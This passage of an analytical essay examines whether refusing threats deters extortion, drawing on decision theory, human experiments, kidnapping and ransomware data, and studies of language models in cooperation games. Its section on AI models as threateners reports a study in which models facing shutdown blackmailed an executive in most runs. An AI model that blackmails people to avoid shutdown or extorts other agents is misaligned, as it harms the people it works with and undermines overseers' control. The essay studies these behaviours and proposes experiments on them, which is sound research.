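Alice's reason to spare Bob depends on how much more likely Carol is to threaten Alice if Alice threatens Bob than if she doesn't. In the example where one target in ten refuses, Alice would hold back only if that difference was more than about 45 percentage points. The 60-point difference in the earlier calculations came from a case Oesterheld made up to show the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence about real agents.

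This rise can differ between pairs of agents that choose alike equally often. Suppose Alice and Carol each threaten people in nine cases out of ten, independently of each other. They choose alike 82% of the time, but learning what Alice did doesn't change the probability that Carol threatens, so the rise is zero. Now suppose each threatens half the time and they still choose alike 82% of the time. Carol is then 82% likely to threaten when Alice does and 18% likely when she doesn't, a rise of 64 points.

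Two agents can be identical and still make uncorrelated decisions. For example, if two copies of a program each decide by tossing a separate coin, one copy's choice gives no evidence about the other's.

### Reasons to expect a strong correlation

Oesterheld starts from exact copies in identical circumstances, which must make the same choice if nothing in them is random. He then adds small differences. One copy has forgotten a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third gets the letter describing the game in a different font. The correlation stays strong as long as the differences don't affect how the copies reason about the choice.

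Hofstadter relied on the players' common rationality instead. Oesterheld thinks similarity is the safer basis, since there is usually no authority to tell people that they are all rational. Even experts disagree about what rationality requires, for example in Newcomb's problem. As *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes it, an agent gets one box in any case and may also take a second box containing a small sum. A highly accurate predictor has put a large sum in the first box only if it expected the agent to leave the second. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers would take both boxes and about 20% only one.

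His main argument for a strong correlation is that ignorance about others makes one's own choice more informative. He calls this "evidential power". The players lost it when the postal worker told them how the others would choose.

In a simple model, the correlation between agents' decisions can quickly disappear. Suppose Alice considers every rate of threats among people like her and Carol, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. If she treats her own decision as a sample of one, she should think Carol is 2/3 likely to threaten if she herself does, and 1/3 likely if she doesn't. The more decisions by other people she has already seen, the weaker her own becomes as evidence about Carol's.

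| Other people Alice has observed | Rise in the chance that Carol threatens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 33 points |
| 1 | 25 points |
| 7 | 10 points |
| 18 | 5 points |
| 97 | 1 point |

With no observations, the rise is enough to justify restraint if a fifth of targets refuse, but not if only a tenth do. The rise would be larger if Alice and Carol closely resembled each other. But most people who could threaten someone have seen or heard of many threats, so the top rows of the table rarely apply to them. Oesterheld similarly thinks the conditions for the idea usually don't hold on Earth, which is why he applies it to distant civilizations.

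Among distant civilizations, weak correlations can also add up. Suppose 99.99% of agents have no correlation with Alice, but a billion others are each one percentage point more likely to cooperate if she does. If Alice cooperates, she can expect ten million more of them to cooperate. Weak correlations help much less with threats, because only agents who could threaten Alice matter, and a target usually has far fewer than a billion possible extortionists. If there were ten and her losses simply added up, about 4.5 percentage points from each would be enough.

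Oesterheld doubts that the correlation is often negative, which would mean that Alice's restraint makes threats against her more likely. Someone who learns that one agent has cooperated would normally raise their estimate of how many others do, if only slightly. Agents also can't all be opposites of one another. If Alice always does the opposite of Carol, and Carol always does the opposite of a third person, then Alice and the third person always choose alike.

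### Does similar reasoning come with similar values?

Extortion happens between agents who want different things. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He gives this as a reason to doubt that evidential cooperation can guide humans or early AIs, and probably even advanced ones.

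If he is right, a high average correlation could matter little to Alice. Suppose her decision to threaten raises the chance that other agents also threaten by 60 percentage points if they share her values, and by 5 points if they don't. If only agents who don't share her values would ever threaten her, her expected loss rises by $95, which is less than the $850 she gains by threatening Bob.

Animals that look and behave alike usually do so because they share an ancestor, and rarely because they evolved the same features separately. Decisions are probably correlated for similar reasons, such as shared genes, upbringing or training, which also shape what an agent values. Accepting the same decision theory wouldn't be enough, because two agents must also have similar evidence and draw similar conclusions from it. Even one person's conclusions can change with her mood, or with who tells her the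 news. Still, her decision after lunch is probably a better guide to what she would have decided before lunch than to what a stranger with the same theory would decide.

Oesterheld responds to this kind of worry by arguing that decision theories are compatible with almost any values. Two agents can both follow evidential decision theory and want opposite things. This shows that such pairs are possible, but the sceptics' claim is about how common they are.

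Agents can also share values in two different senses. If Alice and Carol both want to reduce suffering, they have little to fight over. But if each wants money for herself, having the same kind of motive puts them in conflict. Two selfish copies could be almost perfectly correlated and still be tempted to extort each other. DiGiovanni's argument therefore seems strongest for agents with impersonal goals.

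Kundu and colleagues point out that AI agents who deal with each other commonly run on the same family of models, while each follows its own user's instructions. Two companies, for example, could send agents with identical training to negotiate against each other. Strong correlation between agents who might threaten each other seems most likely in cases like this, although opposed instructions could make them reason differently.

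### Is there a correct estimate?

More basically, the correlation may not be a fact that Alice and Carol could discover. Suppose both are programs that can read each other's code but can't fully work out what it will do. Alice believes, based on rules of thumb she has learned from other code, that if her program answers "threaten", Carol's probably will too.

Ordinary predictions can eventually be checked, but if Alice refrains from threatening Bob, nobody finds out what Carol would have done had Alice threatened him. Since Alice's program could not have output a threat, there may be no fact about what Carol would have done. Two agents could therefore agree about everything they can check, disagree about how correlated their decisions are, and never learn that either was wrong.

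For example, Alice might estimate the rise at 60 points and refrain, while Carol estimates it at 5 points and threatens Alice. Carol has made no mistake that experience would correct. Alice's restraint was also poor evidence of what Carol would do, because Carol didn't share Alice's reason for refraining.

Some estimates are still better than others. The belief that near-copies choose alike has passed many tests, and agents that predict real facts well may come to use similar rules of thumb. Even the person who raised the doubt gave it only about a 20% chance of stopping superintelligent AIs from coordinating, if coordination were all they wanted. Agents could also occasionally make the choice they would otherwise reject to see what happens, which in Alice's case would mean extorting people.

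In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that where agents' estimates can converge, evidential agents will seek evidence about whether they are correlated enough for a deal, provided that getting it takes few resources and it could change their minds. Alice would want to learn how Carol reasons without learning what Carol will do, because her own choice would then no longer be evidence about Carol's. The better Alice understands Carol's reasoning, the harder it will be to avoid working out what Carol will do.

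### Can a threatener's choice be correlated with a target's?

Alice and Carol at least face the same choice, whereas Alice decides whether to threaten and Bob decides whether to pay. In an example from Oesterheld, Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. When someone else hurts his left arm, nobody expects him to bandage the right one. People predict what he will do from Anna's reason for acting, which was to stop the bleeding, rather than from her exact movements.

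Alice's and Bob's decisions can correspond in the same way. If Alice threatens Bob because she thinks a sensible target pays whenever refusing would be worse, Bob will pay if he reasons as she does. If she makes no threat because she thinks a sensible target never rewards threats, Bob would have refused if he reasons the same way. Similar reasoning can therefore lead to successful extortion or to no extortion.

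Baumann suggests in a footnote to *Factors of extortion scenarios* that the correlation might generally be higher in extortion than in the prisoner's dilemma. His reason is that in extortion, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, each side's best action depends on what the other will do.

This gives each side a reason to predict the other, but their choices become correlated only if the predictions are accurate. By contrast, players in a prisoner's dilemma can choose alike without thinking about each other, because they face the same problem. So Baumann's suggestion is plausible for agents who can predict each other well, but much less so for strangers.

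Bob may also need a very strong correlation, since refusing is better for him only if it makes threats more than ten times rarer. If Alice threatens 90% of the people who would pay and 10% of those who would refuse, paying is still slightly better. As with the blackmail letter, an evidential agent benefits from such a correlation only if it settles on its policy before the threat arrives.

### What people do when they don't know the other's choice

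In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published an experiment in which Princeton students played a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The students cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know the other player's choice.

Some students who would have defected if they had known the other player's choice, whatever it was, cooperated when they didn't know it. Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence the other's choice without really believing they can. Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2006. In their experiment, 9% cooperated when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 34% when they didn't know. Other experimenters found that people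 who didn't know the other player's choice cooperated at almost the same rate as those who knew the other had cooperated.

One would expect this pattern if people treat their own choices as evidence of what others will choose, and stop doing so when they have better evidence. But the pattern could also arise because people fail to think through both possibilities when they are uncertain. These experiments also don't measure how well a person's own choice predicts the choices of others. In Hofstadter's game, a player who assumed that everyone would choose as she did was wrong about at least six of the others.

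People may also respond to similarities that provide no evidence of correlated decisions. Kundu and colleagues cite a finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

### Do AI models choose alike?

Models from different companies don't always make the same choices. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had models play games including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, coordination games and auctions. The models converged on rational play in competition, but how much they cooperated varied by company and model generation.

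Sharing a developer doesn't guarantee similar choices, though. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, cooperated 16% of the time. The game's wording also matters, since GPT-4o chose roughly at random in Kundu and colleagues' version.

Newer reasoning models may behave more alike. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 behaved more uniformly than older models without explicit reasoning. They cooperated about 91% of the time with generous counterparts and 18% of the time with extortionate ones. But much of that uniformity came from the models reacting in the same way to what their counterparts did, and an agent that can already see how others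 behave learns little more about them from its own choice.

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether models behave differently when they think they are playing against themselves. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, for games of 20 rounds. In each round, a model received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot, which grew by 60% before the two players split it equally. A model therefore got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed. The researchers told the models either that they faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they faced themselves.

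When both models were told to maximise their own points, each contributed between 2.0 and 3.3 points more per round if it believed it was playing itself. This is consistent with superrational reasoning. But when both were told to put collective welfare first, the same belief lowered their contributions by between 0.4 and 2.8 points, which superrational reasoning doesn't explain. Ordinary reciprocity could also explain some of the generosity, since the game had many rounds.

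The effect was also fragile. Long and Teplica repeated the experiment with reworded instructions, without restating the rules each round or asking for the models' reasoning. The differences for the same pairs of instructions shrank to less than 0.7 points, and some reversed.

### Similar answers and reasoning about similarity

Kundu and colleagues' experiments provide evidence that a model can fail to take into account its resemblance to another model, and can also take into account a resemblance that doesn't exist.

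The researchers first had trouble saying what "similar" meant. When an early prompt told models that they were some percentage similar to their opponent, some took this as a general likeness, while others took it as the chance that their answers were correlated or the chance that both drew their answers from the same distribution. The last two readings can lead to different choices, as they would for the two coin-tossing programs. The researchers then reworded the prompt to refer to how the players reason and reach conclusions.

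With that wording, several models used the score much as the theory recommends. When the researchers increased what each player gained from the other's cooperation, the similarity needed to justify cooperating fell from 50% to 20% in one version and about 10% in another. In response, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B cooperated nearly all the time once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number made no real difference, which is also what the theory recommends.

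However, the models were poor at distinguishing meaningful scores from meaningless ones. They cooperated at about the same rates whether the score supposedly came from an exam, a personality test or questions about moral dilemmas. Only DeepSeek and Gemma largely ignored scores based on random numbers, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score was 100%. Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

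Kundu and colleagues also measured similarity between five models in two ways, using 150 questions from each of four tests. The first method compared the models' answers. The second showed one model another's answers and reasoning and asked it to rate how similar they were. Nearly all the scores were between 62% and 99%. The exceptions were lower scores from the first method on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which the models often gave different answers.

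They then gave the models these scores and had them play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate.

| Test used to measure similarity | Average payoff, scores from comparing answers | Average payoff, scores from the models' own ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
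| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

On the exam, the models rated themselves as similar even though their answers often differed, and they cooperated because of those ratings. A high score could also mislead a model about how the other player would act. GPT 5.4 mini, one of the five models, had defected in the earlier tests even at 100% similarity, so any model that cooperated with it because of a high score was likely to get nothing.

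Other work suggests that models can distinguish a shared name from shared reasoning. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which models' cooperation depended on whether they expected the other player to reason to the same conclusion, not on whether it was the same model.

Answers to Newcomb-like problems show whether a model thinks correlation should affect its choice at all. A dataset that Oesterheld and others released in 2024 gave the first sign that more capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7. If the trend continues, more models will treat their own choices as evidence about what other agents will choose, whether or not that evidence is reliable.

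### How to measure the correlation that matters

Counting how often two agents make the same choice across many situations would give the wrong measure of how strongly their decisions are correlated. If Alice and Carol both make threats whenever threats are profitable, they will often make the same choice. But Alice already knows whether a threat is profitable in her own case, so that agreement gives her no reason for restraint.

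A better test would use a forecaster who knows everything Alice knew just before she decided whether to threaten Bob. The forecaster estimates the chance that Carol will threaten Alice, then learns what Alice did and estimates it again. Suppose the second estimates are reliably more accurate over thousands of cases. The average difference between the second estimates when Alice threatened Bob and when she didn't would then be close to what Alice needs to know, which is how much more likely Carol is to threaten her if she threatens Bob. Some Alices would threaten and others wouldn't, so both kinds of estimate could be checked against what Carol did, although each case would test only one of them.

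AI models would be well suited to testing this because researchers can run them many times and vary one thing at a time. They could compare two agents that share a model but have opposed instructions with two that share goals but come from different companies. If the first pair's decisions were much more closely correlated, DiGiovanni's argument would matter less for threats between such agents, while the opposite result would support it.

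The researchers would then have to tell the agents what they had found and run the test again. If Carol learned that the correlation was strong, she might hold back, as Alice does, or look for a reason to make herself an exception. Alice can rely on the correlation only if it persists once both agents know about it and take it into account when they choose.

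## Do threateners respond to a target's policy of refusing?

The case for refusing threats depends on how threateners behave. There are three main possibilities:

| How the threatener behaves | Threats against known refusers | After a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts the target, then decides | Fewer than against others | Seldom arises |
| Commits before looking | As many as against others | Executes the threat |
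| Plays to an audience | As many, or more | Executes while others are watching |

Whether a target benefits from refusing depends on how much it reduces the frequency of threats and how much worse it makes the outcome of each threat. Most studies measure only one of these effects.

### Threats in the laboratory

The economists Martin Dufwenberg, Flora Li and Alec Smith ran the experiment in *Credible Threats* with 294 people at Virginia Tech. In one version of their game, the first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13. If she grabs instead, the second player must either accept $3 while she keeps $17, or punish her, which leaves both with nothing. Depending on the version, punishing cost the second player between $1 and $5. In half the sessions, the second player could send the first a message. Everyone played 20 rounds against changing, anonymous partners, so punishing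 someone did little for a player's reputation.

First players shared 41% of the time without messages and 58% with them. If players cared only about money, second players would never punish, and threats would be worthless. More than half of the messages contained a threat. In the simplest form of the game, first players shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after any other message. When first players grabbed instead, second players punished them 43% of the time after making a threat and 18% after sending another message.

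A 43% chance of punishment isn't enough to justify giving in. With the payoffs above, grabbing earns more on average unless the chance of punishment is above 59%, and the break-even point ranges from 53% to 67% across all versions. So the targets who gave in might have done better by refusing, although they may have received the most convincing threats.

It's also unclear how far making a threat caused people to punish. Players chose whether to threaten, and those who said they were willing to punish unfair offers sent more threats. The link held when comparing each person's behaviour across rounds, but people may have made threats in the rounds where they already meant to punish. The overall punishment rate was 30% with or without messages, although second players put the chance that they would punish a grab at about 45% with messages and 39% without.

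Dufwenberg, Li and Smith explain the punishments by anger. In their model, a player's frustration is the gap between what she expected and the best she can still get. A second player who expected the first to share was counting on $13. After a grab she can get at most $3, so her frustration is 10. Accepting is then worth

3 − θ × 10 × 17,

where θ measures how prone she is to anger and 17 is what the other player would keep. Punishing is worth zero, so she punishes if θ is above about 0.018. If she had expected the grab, her frustration would be zero and she would accept, however prone to anger she was.

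This suggests that a policy of refusing could also protect Bob in another way. A threat is credible in this model because making it raises the threatener's hopes. If Alice is sure that Bob will refuse, his refusal can't disappoint her, so she has no angry urge to press the button. The data partly fit this, because second players who had expected sharing were more likely to punish a grab, but nobody in the experiment could become known as a refuser.

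One version came closer to testing how threateners respond to resistance. The first player had to grab twice, and the second could send a message only after the first grab. Second players threatened 55% of those who made the first grab, about the same as the 53% in the simpler game, and 55% of the threatened players then backed down. The first grab didn't deter threats, but it was also a poor sign of a firm policy because the player could reverse it without penalty.

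### Refusing an extortionate partner

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) studied extortion without any announced threat. Sixty German students each played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, without knowing that their partner was a computer program. The most extortionate program cooperated 69% of the time after both had cooperated, 54% of the time after it had defected against a cooperating student, and never after the student had defected.

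Over many rounds, such a program limits the student's earnings above the mutual-defection payoff to about a third of its own. The student still earns the most by always cooperating, because defecting lowers both players' earnings. Other students faced generous programs, which offered similar incentives to cooperate but let the student earn at least as much as the program.

The students cooperated 68% of the time with generous programs and 34% of the time with extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing against extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one student in thirty playing against generous ones. Against the most extortionate program, a student who cooperated ten percentage points less often earned 1.1 cents less per round, and the program earned 2.9 cents less.

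The extortionate programs always earned more than their human partners, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. An extortionist who could change strategy would therefore have had a reason to become generous. These programs couldn't change, so the students who held out gained nothing by it, except perhaps satisfaction. Some may have thought they were teaching another person a lesson. When people know they face a computer and play for long enough, they learn to cooperate with extortionate programs about as much as with generous ones, and extortion then pays better.

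Milinski (2021), in *Extortion a prosocial strategy*, notes that disciplining the other player cannot bring later benefits in a one-shot game but may do so in a repeated game. Whether it works also depends on what else the extortionist stands to gain. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), people played against each other, and whoever finished ahead received a bonus. Under these conditions, the extortionists refused to give way, and their partners had to accept it. The bonus had much the same effect as Alice's nineteen onlookers, since it made up for what the extortionist lost when a partner resisted.

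Unequal power can also make extortion profitable. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski found that some players quickly began to exploit their partners and made a substantial net gain compared with non-extortionate players in the same position.

In all these games, players learned about each other from earlier rounds. The results are therefore evidence about ordinary reciprocity, and they would look the same whether or not any player treated their own choice as a sign of what others would do.

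### Do no-ransom policies reduce kidnapping?

Governments that publicly refuse to pay ransoms have a policy like Bob's. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) traces the American policy to March 1973, when the terrorist group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum. President Nixon said at a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard this on the news and killed both men, along with a Belgian official, within hours.

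Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, found evidence that paying encourages kidnapping. They compared the United States and Britain, which say they don't make concessions, with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries that reportedly do. They estimated how kidnappers' successes in winning concessions affect later kidnappings, using a statistical model that allows the underlying rate of kidnappings to jump at unknown dates. Depending on the group of countries, they estimated that these successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings for 2001 to 2013, and 26% to 57% more for 1978 to 2013. In Horner's *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), a university press release, Sandler described giving in as roughly trading one hostage for another.

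New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The think tank collected public reports of 1,185 Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001, and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped.

| Country | Reported policy | Hostages since 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Refuses | 225 |
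| Italy | Makes concessions | 148 |
| France | Makes concessions | 143 |
| Britain | Refuses | 137 |

These findings conflict less than they seem to. New America compared totals across countries, whereas Brandt and colleagues estimated how concessions changed the number of kidnappings over time. The United States could top the list because it is large, powerful and widely hated, and still have suffered fewer kidnappings than it would have if it had paid. Britain and France, which have similar populations, are a fairer comparison, and their totals are almost the same. But interpreting that similarity would require figures on how many British and French people were in dangerous places.

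The estimates of Brandt and colleagues may also partly reflect where kidnappers were strong. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda groups took many hostages in formerly French parts of North Africa, where Europeans were easier targets than Americans or Britons. A gang that nobody can stop is likely to collect ransoms and keep kidnapping, even if the ransoms don't cause the later kidnappings. The model's shifting rates may account for some of this, but probably not all.

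The two groups of countries also behaved more alike than their policies suggest. According to Jenkins, kidnappers won concessions in about 11% of American cases and 10% of British ones between 2001 and 2013, compared with 24% for the ten countries known for making them. In some of the American cases, another government or a private party may have made the concession. The American government also broke its own rule in the 1980s, when it secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. Good Authority, a political science site, notes that families, employers and insurers pay most ransoms. A kidnapper who wants cash may have little reason to care whether a government refuses to pay.

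Concessions could cause kidnappings even if kidnappers don't predict who will pay. Gangs use ransoms to buy weapons and pay recruits, so a gang that takes hostages at random would take more of them after a large payment. A policy of refusing would then reduce kidnapping by leaving gangs with less money, and much of the benefit would go to citizens of other countries.

### Kidnappers who don't care about the policy

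A kidnapper can respond to a government's policy only if he knows who he is taking. Jenkins thinks that terrorists often seize whoever is available, and that in some countries criminal gangs kidnap people and sell them to terrorists. A hostage's nationality may then matter only after the kidnappers learn it, when it helps determine whether the hostage lives.

Some kidnappers have aims that a refusal doesn't block. Liu and Eisner (2024) note in *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?* that a vast number of kidnappings lead to no demands. Kidnappers may want publicity, or human shields against bombing. Rebels also use kidnapping to punish people who don't pay rebel "taxes". In these cases the hostage's government may not be the target of a threat.

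Kidnappers who do want concessions seem more responsive. Brazil released 15 prisoners in 1969 to free the American ambassador, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. In Argentina, where the government took a hard line, guerrillas turned to companies instead, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government's refusal may have protected officials while putting executives at greater risk. This is consistent with threateners predicting how their targets will respond, but it also shows why one target's success in deterring threats can overstate the benefit to targets as a whole.

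Jenkins considers the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it. Both can be true because paying a ransom adds a reward for kidnapping, but refusing to pay leaves the other rewards in place. He thinks catching kidnappers and breaking up their gangs matters more than whether targets concede. Brandt and colleagues found that killing terrorists generally didn't reduce kidnappings, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups.

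In March 1991, Italy tried to make refusal compulsory with a law that allowed the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnapping victim and the victim's close family so that they couldn't pay. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, count an average of 46 kidnappings a year from 1974 to 1984 and about ten a year from 1985 to 1994. Most of the fall therefore came before the law, and Barbieri and Mete treat the law as only part of the explanation, along with the growing drug trade, policing and party politics. The law may still have helped to prevent a revival.

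Kidnappings can also influence people other than the target. The 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, used them to build a reputation that made other people quicker to pay for protection. Islamic State's treatment of its hostages in Syria could be a more brutal example. It released 14 of 16 continental Europeans, while all four Americans died in captivity, three of them murdered. Jenkins notes that captors sometimes kill hostages to put pressure on the governments of those they still hold, so Islamic State may have murdered the three Americans to get more ransom money for the Europeans. But it also hated the United States and was under American bombardment, and we can't tell the two motives apart in these cases.

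### What refusing costs the hostages

With these figures, we can roughly repeat the calculation for Bob, who did better by refusing only if refusing made threats more than ten times rarer. Suppose a country that refuses concessions suffers 100 kidnappings and would suffer 187 if it made them, the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues. Suppose also that policy alone explains the differences in how hostages fare.

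| Outcome | If it refuses (100 hostages) | If it concedes (187 hostages) | Increase in kidnappings at which refusing breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murdered, if jihadists are the captors | 47 | 22 | 292% |
| Dead, still captive or missing, for all captors | 43 | 36 | 126% |

The first row uses murder rates of 47% for American hostages of jihadist groups and 12% for other Westerners, from a 2015 West Point study that Jenkins cites. The second uses New America's rates of 43% for Americans and 19% for all Westerners. On these assumptions, refusing leads to more deaths even if concessions nearly double the number of kidnappings.

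But the assumption about policy is almost certainly too strong. Jihadists might murder many American hostages even if Washington paid. If they would still murder more than about 25% of them, conceding would cause more murders than refusing. The table also leaves out the suffering of the extra 87 hostages and anyone terrorists kill with weapons bought with ransom money.

France allows only a messy before-and-after comparison. In 2010 it resolved to pay fewer ransoms, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in New America's data came after that. But France also decided to attempt more rescues, and some of the hostages died in raids or in reprisals for them. It also kept paying some ransoms.

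These policies work mostly through reputation, which even a causal agent has reason to protect. The studies can therefore help show whether threateners respond to expected refusals, but they do not test whether governments or kidnappers treat their own decisions as evidence about anyone else's.

### Ransomware

Ransomware gangs often attack before they know how a victim will respond. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with them, reported that the share of its clients who paid fell from 85% in early 2019 to 25% at the end of 2024. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about $814 million in 2024, 35% less than the year before. Known attacks increased in the second half of 2024 even as payments fell.

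This is what we would expect if threateners have low costs and can't tell which targets will refuse. If one victim in four pays, attacks are profitable as long as a ransom brings in more than three times what a failed attack costs. Widespread refusal has clearly reduced what gangs earn, but it may have to become much more common before they stop attacking. Many victims who refuse can restore their data from backups, but the others may lose it. We can't tell from the totals how many attacks there would have been if victims had kept paying.

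### AI models as threateners

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested language models that handled email for a fictional company. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Those models are now several generations old, so these rates are a poor guide to how often current models would do the same.

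The tests showed that models could decide on blackmail without anyone suggesting it. The tests weren't designed to find out whether a model considers the target's policy, since nothing in the scenario showed how the executive responded to threats. Researchers could easily add an old email showing that he had reported an earlier blackmailer to the police and accepted the scandal. If models then blackmailed him much less often, they would be responding to his predicted refusal. Other versions could mention that several executives would hear of the outcome, or give the model a chance to withdraw the threat after he refused.

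The experiments on surrogate goals by Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues made models the targets of threats rather than the threateners, but included no threatener who could learn from the models' answers.

### Varying correlation and threats together

None of these studies varies both the correlation between agents' decisions and the opportunity to make threats. Kundu and colleagues varied language models' beliefs about how similar they were, but in games without extortion. A combined experiment could arrange several models in a circle and let each decide whether to threaten the next with a button like Alice's, so that each model is both a possible threatener and a possible target.

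To keep the payoffs simple, a program would answer for the targets and refuse at a rate that all the models know. It would also press the button after every refusal. The models would choose in isolation, and the researchers would reveal the choices only at the end, so no model could influence the one behind it.

The researchers could vary the correlation by changing who sits behind each model. If copies nearly always choose alike and an unrelated agent's choice is independent, putting a copy there 60% of the time gives a correlation of about 0.6. They would have to measure this rather than assume it, and tell the models the result. With the payoffs from the earlier calculation, a model that follows evidential decision theory and cares only about its own money should choose as follows:

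| Rise in the chance of being threatened, if it threatens | No targets refuse | 10% refuse | 50% refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Threatens | Threatens | Threatens |
| 25 points | Threatens | Threatens | Refrains |
| 60 points | Threatens | Refrains | Refrains |

A causal agent with the same aims would make threats in all nine cases, and a model that avoided extortion in general would make none. The first column is a useful check because a selfish model gains nothing by refraining if nobody refuses. A model that refrained there, but not when the correlation was zero, would probably be reacting to the idea of similarity, as some of Kundu and colleagues' models did when their scores came from coin tosses.

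A second stage would replace the program with models that choose their own policies for answering threats. Some threateners would see the target's policy before deciding whether to threaten, some only after committing to a decision, and some never. If a policy of refusing reduced threats only in the first group, the threateners would be responding to their prediction of the target's answer. The researchers could then add onlookers to see whether the threats came back.

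Researchers could also make the target a copy of the threatener. Repeating the game with many models would show how often shared reasoning leads to successful extortion, how often it leads to no extortion, and whether copies press the button less often than players that aren't copies.
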